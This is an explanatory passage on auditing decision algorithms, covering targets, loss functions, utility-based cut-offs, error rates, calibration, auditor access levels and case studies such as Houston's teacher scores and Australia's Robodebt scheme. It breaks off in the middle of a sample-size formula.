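# Auditing deployed decision algorithms and specifying what they should optimise

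## What is a decision algorithm, and what does it mean for it to have an objective?

A decision algorithm is a procedure that takes data about a person or a case and returns a decision, or a recommendation for an official, doctor or recruiter to act on. Welfare agencies use decision algorithms to choose whom to investigate for fraud, hospitals to choose which patients get extra care, employers to shortlist applicants, and online platforms to choose which posts each user sees. The procedure normally combines a model, which turns the data into a number, with a decision rule, which turns the number into an action.

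Most decision algorithms are narrow AI systems, meaning systems built or deployed for one defined task, whatever technology they use. A tool that ranks CVs might be a one-page points formula, a statistical model trained on the employer's own hiring records, or a general-purpose language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with instructions to rank CVs. If the tool uses a language model, the company that trained the model and the employer that deploys it are often different organisations, and Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that anyone examining the tool may need access to both.

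The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of decision software. The first involves no learning and applies rules people have already written, such as the eligibility conditions for a benefit. The second imitates past human judgements, such as the marks teachers gave to essays. The third predicts an outcome and bases the decision on the prediction. Questions about objectives matter most for this third kind, because nobody writes its rule, which is learned from data after someone decides what to predict.

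### From past records to a decision

Imagine a benefit office that receives 1,000 applications for housing support each month. Some contain errors or false statements that would lead the office to pay too much. An inspector can find these by checking the applications, but each check takes hours of staff time and delays the payment, so the office wants to check only some of the applications.

The office's analysts start with several years of past applications that inspectors checked. From each application they extract features, which are the model's inputs, such as household size, declared income and recent changes of address. They then choose a target variable, or label, which is the recorded quantity the model will predict. Here the label is 1 if the inspector recorded an overpayment and 0 if not.

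Next they need a loss function, a formula that gives each prediction a penalty based on how far it is from the label. With squared loss, a prediction of 0.3 gets a penalty of (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the inspector recorded an overpayment and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 if not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the total penalty over the past records is as low as the method can get it. The companion chapter *Classification* shows that the score with the lowest expected squared loss is the probability of the outcome given the features. Real data sets are rarely large enough for a model to learn this probability exactly, but a well-trained model comes close, so the office can treat its score for a new application as an estimated probability of overpayment.

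The office still needs a decision rule to turn each score into a decision. The rule is usually a cut-off, such as sending every application that scores above 0.2 to an inspector and paying the rest.

### Four meanings of "objective"

Someone who says the office's algorithm "has the objective of catching overpayments" could mean the goal, the target variable, the training loss or the decision rule, and these can easily diverge.

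The goal is what the people responsible want. The head of the office might describe it as paying everyone the right amount, on time, without scaring off people who are entitled to help. That statement is not in the software, and often the institution doesn't have one either, since decision makers may lack a clear goal or have several that conflict.

The target variable, a recorded overpayment, is much narrower. It leaves out tenants whom the office underpaid and families that fell behind on rent during a check. It also depends on which applications past inspectors opened and what they looked for. Analysts tend to choose such variables because the data exist. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* calls this a "target of convenience", and gives the example of police forces that predict arrests because nobody can observe all crime.

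Guerdan (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a model's target. They wanted a target that was valid, meaning that it captured the thing of interest, but also simple, predictable, portable and feasible to build with the resources they had. Some replaced a label with another when the original proved too hard to predict. This improves the model's measured performance but can move the model further from the goal. Language models are now sometimes used to make the same choice, and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines whether those used to write a risk analysis estimate the outcome that the decision requires.

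By "objective function", a machine-learning engineer would normally mean the training loss, the formula whose value training makes as small as possible. Squared loss depends only on the prediction's distance from the label. A prediction that is 0.3 too high therefore adds the same loss as one that is 0.3 too low, although the first may lead to a needless investigation and the second to a missed overpayment.

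Changing the decision rule changes how people are treated, even if the model stays the same. A cut-off of 0.05 might put half of all applicants under investigation, and a cut-off of 0.6 almost none. The office can change the cut-off in a minute without retraining the model, but the model will still predict recorded overpayments.

Keeping these layers apart helps show what a disagreement is about. If the office's real aim is to cut spending, recorded overpayments are a fairly good label. A critic who complains that the label ignores underpaid tenants is then objecting to the aim, and a better label would not answer the complaint. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* also identifies an advantage of prediction. Officials who commission a model have to name a target, which others can then dispute, whereas officials who write rules by hand can leave their purpose vague. The drawback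 is that they have to fit every consideration they care about into that one target variable.

### Utility functions and the cut-off

A sensible cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, usually describes this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is given the act. The standard advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility.

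The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the idea with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stand in the same order, but leaving the umbrella yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order.

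The benefit office faces a choice of this form with every application. Let *p* be the probability that the application contains an overpayment. Let *B* be how much better it is to check than to ignore an application that does contain one, and let *C* be how much worse it is to check than to leave alone an application that does not. Checking brings an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, so the office should check when

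*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a correct flag is worth 4 and a wrong flag is worth −1, the cut-off is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. If a correct flag is worth 1 and a wrong flag is worth −4, the cut-off is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and the office should check only when it is fairly sure.

Medicine uses the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version, by Pauker and Kassirer, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. *B* and *C* are differences between acting and not acting, so the benefit of a correct flag already includes the harm of a miss, and adding that harm separately would count it twice. The ratio between *B* and *C* is a matter of judgement and varies between clinicians and between patients (Rousson and Zumbrunn,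 2011, *Decision curve analysis revisited*).

Anybody who knows the cut-off *t* can also run the formula backwards to find the ratio that would justify it, *B*/*C* = (1 − *t*)/*t*. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of treating at a 5 per cent risk, which implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly. A cut-off of 0.5 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. In this sense a classifier, which is a model plus a rule for sorting cases into classes, has a utility function even if nobody wrote one down. The relative weight of the two errors comes from whoever set the cut-off, perhaps by leaving a default unchanged, and not from any preference of the model.

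This method recovers only the ratio between *B* and *C*, since doubling both leaves the cut-off unchanged. If the office flags the 200 highest scores because it has inspectors for only 200 cases, the implied *C* includes the scarcity of inspectors as well as the burden on applicants. *B* goes mostly to the public purse, while *C* falls mostly on applicants whose payments arrive late, so an office that sets a cut-off is comparing some people's gains with other people's losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article points out that if utility measures an individual's preferences, there is no clear way to compare one person's utility with another's.

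### Counting the errors

Suppose the office applies the cut-off of 0.2 to one month's 1,000 applications and, this time, inspectors check all of them, including those with low scores.

| | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 true positives | 140 false positives | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 760 true negatives | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

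"Positive" here only means flagged. In hiring, the positive class is usually the desirable one, so a false negative is a good candidate whom the employer turned away. In fraud or loan-default prediction, the positive class is the undesirable one, so the person with a grievance is the false positive. *Classification* describes this reversal as a common source of confusion.

The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the rule flags, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of correct applications that the rule flags, here 140 out of 900, or about 16 per cent. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged applications that turn out to be correct, here 140 out of 200, or 70 per cent. A press release could accurately report the 16 per cent and a newspaper the 70 per cent, though both figures describe the same 140 people. Of these two rates, the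 office could calculate only the second in an ordinary month, because inspectors would never open the 800 unflagged applications and nobody would know how many of them were correct. Comparing these rates between groups of applicants is a common way to test fairness, though the tests can conflict.

Accuracy, the share of cases a rule gets right, is a poor guide here. The office's rule is right in 820 of 1,000 cases, while a rule that never flagged anyone would be right in 900. But by the office's own values, its rule yields 60 × 4 − 140 × 1 = 100 units more than flagging no one, and checking everyone would yield 100 × 4 − 900 × 1 = −500. If 4 and 1 are the right values, the office's rule is better than never flagging anyone, despite being less accurate.

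All this relies on calibration. Scores are calibrated if the predicted outcome occurs at the rate each score states, so that it occurs in about 30 per cent of cases with a score of 0.3. Calibration describes groups of cases, so a calibrated 0.3 does not identify which three applications in ten contain an overpayment, and a score can be calibrated overall yet wrong for some subgroup. With calibrated scores, a change in the harm from each kind of error requires only a new cut-off, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021). Without calibrated scores, following the formula can lead to the wrong decisions. If only one in ten of the applications that score just above 0.2 contains an overpayment, each check there has an expected value of 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, so the office does harm by its own reckoning while following the rule exactly. Scores are also calibrated only to the label, so a score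 that matches recorded overpayments perfectly can still be a poor guide to anything else the office cares about.

### Audits and auditors

An audit is a systematic evaluation of a system against stated criteria, done so that people other than the system's builders can rely on the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines it similarly, and includes both retrospective audits of what a system has done and prospective audits, which take place before deployment or test cases that have not yet arisen. The 2026 book *Auditing AI*, as quoted by Diakopoulos, defines an audit broadly as any rigorous evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards attached to an AI system. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist who co-wrote the book, defines it more narrowly in Scheffler's *Opening AI's black box* (2026) as probing a system and measuring its outputs without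 access to its internals. An auditor's level of access limits what the audit can establish.

It also matters who does the auditing. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organization under audit, from external auditors, whom it hires under contract, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. For the benefit office, these might be its own quality team, an accounting firm, and a regulator, newspaper or university group.

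Papers disagree about what counts as an audit and which auditors are independent, so how much assurance an "independent audit" gives depends on the definition used. *AI auditing* (2024) counts every auditor with a contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts a contractor's work as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as a ban on selling the client other services, or selection of the auditor by government. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profit groups has exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems but does not conventionally count as auditing. Auditors without a contract are freer to choose what to examine, but they usually struggle to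 get the information they need.

Algorithm audits grew out of tests for discrimination in housing and employment. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the method to American civic groups and researchers of the 1940s and 1950s. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies that sent testers to ask about homes in person and documented discrimination against Black tenants and buyers. Researchers match the testers as closely as they can on everything except the characteristic under study. Later researchers mailed employers fictitious CVs that differed in a signal such as the applicant's name, and counted the replies. Some algorithm audits automate the same design with programs that pose as users of a platform, though people now apply "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. A paired test can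 catch an employer who treats two equally good candidates differently, but it doesn't question the employer's idea of a good candidate.

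## Why does the basis of an automated decision need checking?

The usual case for auditing a decision algorithm rests on four claims. The decision matters a great deal to the person concerned. That person cannot see what the decision is based on. The algorithm's accuracy on past cases does not show that the basis for its decisions is sound. Because the same procedure handles every case, one mistake harms many people. If all four are true, somebody other than the builders should examine how the algorithm reaches its decisions.

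None of the four claims holds for every automated decision. Choosing the next song in a playlist matters little, for instance, and some agencies publish their rules in full. Two well-documented cases, from Texas and Australia, are a good test of how far the claims hold when the stakes are high.

### Teacher scores in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District judged teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much their students improved on standardised tests compared with the state average. The software company SAS computed the scores with its product EVAAS. Each teacher received one of five ratings based on the score divided by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty), and a result below −2 meant the lowest rating. A teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although an expert witness saw no meaningful difference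 between them.

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), a ruling of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, reports that a school district admitted it had never verified its teachers' scores or paid anyone else to do so. SAS, whose code produced the scores, treated that code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The judge called this "house-of-cards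 fragility", since no teacher could confirm her own score without the data behind all the others.

The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court held that this made their hearings unfair. The Houston judge held that teachers likewise had a right to test their scores, and let their claim of unfair procedure go forward.

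The teachers lost on their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of having effective teachers. The judge wrote that the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated the score correctly by its own method. The ruling therefore helps teachers whose scores are miscalculated, but not those whose correctly calculated scores measure the wrong thing.

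The two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to the press release reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). According to the teachers' union AFT, the district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel that included teachers to discuss appraisals.

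### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded repayment of welfare benefits. It used a fixed formula, not machine learning. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated the person's benefits and demanded repayment of the difference, sometimes with a 10 per cent penalty.

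But Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would apply that average to the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing and calculate a debt. She would not owe it, even though the tax office's figure and the division are both correct.

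Uneven earnings were common. In 2014 about 53 per cent of Australian casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed benefit data for the Commission, points out in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs.

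Before Robodebt, the department had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Its officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and asked employers for details. Under Robodebt it sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to prove the averaged figures wrong, sometimes for earnings from five years before, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

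The Commission found that officials had good reason to know the scheme was unlawful. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the legislation. The next year's proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly threw out debts based on averaging. The department corrected those cases but continued the scheme, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish such decisions.

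The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside body that investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. But department staff had contributed heavily to the report, and senior officials had given the Ombudsman a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice. For the next two years ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

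Robodebt ended in November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. By then the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. These totals come from the Federal Court judgment on the latest class action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government refunded the money and cancelled the unpaid debts. It also paid about A$112 million under a first settlement, which the court approved in 2021.

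The Commission's inquiry then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who had repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), which puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

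### How well the four claims hold up

The stakes were high in both cases. Teachers lost jobs, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to debts raised under Robodebt. Even a decision that only flags someone for investigation can do harm, since a welfare office may then demand bank statements or visit the person's home.

In both cases, people also couldn't see the basis of the decision, but for different reasons. EVAAS was complicated and its owner kept it secret. The Robodebt formula was simple enough to explain in two sentences, but the debt notices didn't explain it. In a case like that, a letter that honestly explained the formula might do more good than an audit.

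Both cases show that a calculation can be correct and still be a bad reason for a decision. The risk is greater with a learned model, because the past records used to judge its accuracy may share its faults. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, built by the consulting firm Accenture, to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. According to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), the model had 315 input variables and learned from past fraud cases. If inspectors had investigated some groups more closely than others, those groups would be over-represented among the known cases, and a model that reproduced the pattern would look accurate.

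Rotterdam could have compared how often its model flagged different groups, but it told journalists that it had never run code to do so, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. CNAF, the French agency that pays family and housing benefits, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Neither body could therefore have known whether its model was biased. When Lighthouse Reports obtained and tested Rotterdam's model, a non-Dutch mother short of money was among the profiles with the highest risk scores, and being young or speaking little Dutch raised the score further.

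A caseworker who misunderstands the law affects only her own cases, whereas Robodebt made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. But a uniform mistake is also easier to find and undo. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that depended on it and cancel them together. It could not have done that with thousands of separate misjudgements by caseworkers.

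The argument also needs a fifth claim, seldom stated, that an audit would find the fault and someone would then act on it. Robodebt is strong evidence that this can fail. The Ombudsman's review made things worse, because it gave ministers something to quote. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations; without something like that duty, an agency can choose what an auditor sees.

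### The right to learn the basis of a decision

Some laws let the affected person ask for the reasons. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

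The EU Court of Justice has read both articles broadly. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it merely supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. On that view, a rejected customer might be unable to get an explanation, because the bank does not know how the agency calculates the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Houston's school district had similarly argued that the value-added score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The Texas judge rejected this because the district had told managers in its own policies to get rid of low scorers.

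In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet that requirement, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might. If the company says that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs her interests against the company's and decides how much she may see. A member state may not impose a blanket rule denying access whenever trade secrets are at stake.

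In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders cannot just state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the model is complicated. However, the official commentary on the regulation says that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant may therefore learn that "length of employment" was a reason without learning whether another year in the job would have helped.

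These rights would have helped with Robodebt, where a truthful explanation of one debt would have exposed the formula behind all of them. They are much less useful for detecting bias. A mother in Rotterdam who learned exactly why her score was high would still not know whether the city flagged mothers like her more often than their errors justified. Someone would have to examine many people's results together to find that out.

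### Are people any easier to check?

The best counter-argument is that human decisions are hard to examine too. A manager who rejects a candidate may lie about the reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun the decision with a different name on the CV. An algorithm leaves training data, a chosen target and a rule that an examiner can run again. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can therefore make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law requires their owners to keep and produce these records.

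Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) modelled the idea mathematically in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. In the hiring version of their model, many employers each fill a fixed number of jobs. All want productive workers, but some place less value on the output of a disadvantaged group. The regulator does not know which employers are biased or which facts about applicants predict productivity. It can only forbid employers to use certain facts.

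Without algorithms, the regulator faces a trade-off. If it bans only the use of group membership, biased employers will turn to other facts that correlate with it, such as addresses. If it bans those too, unbiased employers may lose information they need.

For example, let θ be the chance that an applicant will be productive, and *p* the share of similar applicants who belong to the majority. An unbiased employer ranks applicants by θ, while a biased one ranks them by θ × [*a* *p* + *b*(1 − *p*)], where *a*, the weight on the majority, is larger than *b*, the weight on the disadvantaged group. Suppose that *a* is 1.8 and *b* is 0.2, that a strong CV raises θ from 0.5 to 0.6, and that address and group make no further difference to productivity.

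| Applicants | θ | *p* | Value to biased employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CV, north side | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Weak CV, north side | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Strong CV, south side | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Weak CV, south side | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

If employers may use addresses, the biased one hires northerners with weak CVs ahead of southerners with strong ones. If the regulator bans addresses, and applicants with each kind of CV are split evenly between the two sides of town, then *p* is 0.7 for strong CVs and 0.4 for weak ones. The biased employer values them at 0.79 and 0.42, so it now ranks applicants as an unbiased employer would.

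To impose the right ban, the regulator has to know that addresses do not predict productivity. In the model, it learns this when employers disclose their training data, training procedure and decision rule. It then allows every fact that predicts productivity and bans everything else, including group membership. Biased and unbiased employers with the same predictions and the same number of jobs will then hire the same people, so discrimination, which Rambachan and colleagues define as the difference between whom the two kinds of employer hire, falls to zero. If employers disclose only the decision rule, the regulator can see that they use addresses but not whether addresses predict productivity, and discrimination can persist.

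The result depends on demanding assumptions. Applicants with the same relevant characteristics must be equally productive on average, whichever group they belong to. The regulator must want to rank applicants much as unbiased employers would, which Rambachan and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. Applicants with better prospects must also be more likely to belong to the majority. If *p* were instead 0.2 for strong CVs and 0.8 for weak ones, the biased employer would value these applicants at 0.31 and 0.74 respectively, and hire the weaker candidates even without seeing addresses.

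The most important caveat for auditing is that the disclosure result assumes the algorithm has learned the true relationship between applicants' characteristics and their productivity. Real employers have only records such as performance reviews. If managers mark one group down unfairly, the disclosed data will show which characteristics predict bad reviews, and the regulator could approve the use of those characteristics. Earlier in the paper, Rambachan and colleagues allow for a faulty measure, but there a well-meaning planner makes the decisions and corrects for the fault using her own beliefs about the bias. Hiring can also be unequal when there is no discrimination. In the example, 70 per cent of the applicants with strong CVs belong to the majority, so most of the people hired would too.

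The counter-argument is therefore right that algorithms can be easier to check than people, but this is a reason to audit them rather than a substitute for auditing. Houston's teachers were not given any of the three kinds of disclosure in full, and their scores were harder to question than a head teacher's opinion would have been.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that disclosure would give away their trade secrets. Houston's school district argued that protecting teachers' rights could not justify putting SAS out of business. The judge agreed, but replied that SAS's secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public body cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, it should drop the policy and let the company keep its secret. That solution works for a government because it has constitutional duties and can choose another method. For private firms,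 the European approach of showing the material to a court or regulator is more practical. This is enough in the Rambachan model, where only the regulator sees the disclosures. An algorithm's owner can also sometimes run an outsider's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for journalists studying its welfare model, but the outsider then has to trust the results.

The other common objection is that people will game a rule once they know it. The risk depends on what they can change. Nobody could have exploited the news that Robodebt averaged past income, because the income was already on record. If a benefit office announced that it checks everyone who has recently changed address, however, dishonest applicants could simply not report a move. This is a reason to keep the list of warning signs from the public, but not from an auditor who is bound to confidentiality. The office can also explain a decision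 to the person concerned after making it. Such explanations still reveal part of the rule, especially if people share them, so an office that relies on easily faked details will have to choose between good explanations and a rule that keeps working.

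## What can an auditor establish with each kind of access?

An auditor with permission to examine an algorithm may still see very little of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the score behind each decision. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material, such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. An auditor with all of this material may still be unable to run the model.

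Auditors who are more independent of a company tend to have less access to its systems. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own staff typically have white-box access, trusted outside firms have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Academics and campaign groups usually have only black-box access.

### Testing a system from outside

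The simplest black-box method is a paired test, which works like the matched CVs that researchers once posted to employers. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the benefit office's model counts a recent change of address against applicants. She submits two realistic applications that are identical except that one includes a recent move. If the office's software flags only that one, the move made the difference. If the software has a random element, she needs to repeat the test.

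This is strong evidence of cause and effect, but only for one application. The move might not matter for applicants with other incomes, and the test doesn't show why the model treats it as a warning sign. Finding no difference can also mislead. If nationality is not an input, changing it will have no effect, even if the model flags foreigners more often because it uses their language skills.

Auditors cannot test how a platform adapts to each user with a single input, so they write programs that pose as users over time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes one such study of the *New York Times* website. Two computer scientists simulated one reader who picked articles at random and others who clicked on articles that particular Twitter users had shared. They compared the topics that the site recommended to each.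 Because they controlled the clicks, they could link differences in the recommendations to differences in reading history. But a scripted account only roughly imitates a person. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, note that the imitation is especially weak when more than the first few interactions matter.

Auditors can instead ask real users to donate data, usually by installing a browser extension that records what a platform actually shows them. However, the volunteers differ from one another in ways the auditor cannot observe, so it is hard to tell which characteristic led to which result. People who agree to share their data may also differ from those who refuse.

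An auditor can also analyse records of past decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, makes such records the normal source of evidence. Unlike invented test cases, they show what happened to real applicants. But the auditor cannot vary the inputs, and the records may have gaps. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules don't let auditors infer a missing race or sex, so applicants who did not state theirs are excluded from that part of the analysis. The rules also allow some of the data to be left out, as long as the audit discloses the omission.

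All these methods can show that a problem exists, but none can show that a system has no problems, because nobody can try every input. Even if each of the 315 variables in Rotterdam's fraud model had only two possible values, there would be more than 10⁹⁴ different applicants to test.

### Scores, parameters and paperwork

Grey-box access lets an auditor see differences in scores that don't show up in the decisions. With a cut-off of 0.2, the benefit office treats applications that score 0.19 and 0.02 identically, although one more unfavourable detail might get the first one flagged. If the auditor also has the outcomes, she can check whether the scores are calibrated. But she cannot infer from a difference in average scores that two groups are flagged at different rates, because one group's average could be higher while both have the same share of people above the cut-off.

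The benefit of white-box access depends on the model. If the model is a one-page points formula, anyone who reads it knows exactly how each input affects the result. A large neural network has far too many parameters to understand this way, but access to them still makes some tests more powerful. The auditor can calculate how a tiny change in each input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. With black-box access, she would have to estimate these effects from many queries.

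White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, she can only look for signs of this in conversations she collects. White-box access also lets her train a separate classifier to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If no classifier can do so, the chatbot probably isn't adapting to them. An auditor could use the same test to look for traces of an applicant's sex in a language model that ranks CVs. Failing to find them wouldn't prove they are absent, because a better classifier might succeed. Finding them wouldn't show that the model uses the information. The next section explains why it is difficult to infer a model's reasons from its parameters.

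An auditor needs outside-the-box access to learn how the builders chose the label, whom they left out of the training data and what their own tests found, because she cannot learn this from the outputs or the parameters. In 2017 Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Anyone with access to the formula could have questioned this, but the public learned of it only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

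Reviewing code can also expose plain errors. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a review that found an undisclosed function in DNA-matching software used in criminal cases. The function discarded data and could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match. But large companies have so much code that few of their own engineers understand all of it, and harmful behaviour usually emerges when the code runs on real data and is rarely written into a particular line. If a company supplies only a plain-English description of its code, the auditor also has to check that the description is accurate.

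An auditor with access only to documents and data cannot establish how the finished model behaves. The same training data can produce many different models, some less fair than others, depending on the settings and even on the random numbers used at the start of training.

Companies sometimes alter the data they give auditors to protect people's privacy, and this can weaken an audit. Harpenau and colleagues describe a scheme in which a platform adds random noise to its statistics before releasing them, which means auditors need samples about four times as large. They also report that artificial records designed to resemble the real ones gave unreliable results in at least some cases.

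### An audit as a hypothesis test

With any kind of access, an auditor who compares two groups has to decide whether the difference between them could be due to chance. Cen and Alur suggest treating the audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the null hypothesis is that the system complies with the rule, a false positive is a finding that a compliant system breaks the rule, and a false negative is a failure to detect a real violation.

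The auditor must first settle what the rule is, because two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions if they use different criteria. Vadlamani and colleagues show this with the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending in American criminal cases. The news organisation ProPublica called it unfair because Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, and the developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

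Suppose an employer's software shortlists 20 per cent of applicants from one group and 16 per cent from another. The ratio of the two rates is 0.8, which is the boundary in the "four-fifths rule", a rough test for discrimination in American employment law. How many applicants does an auditor need to detect this difference? By convention, she accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if the true rates are equal. She also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The standard formula for the number in each group is

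*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84] / (0.20 − 0.16)².

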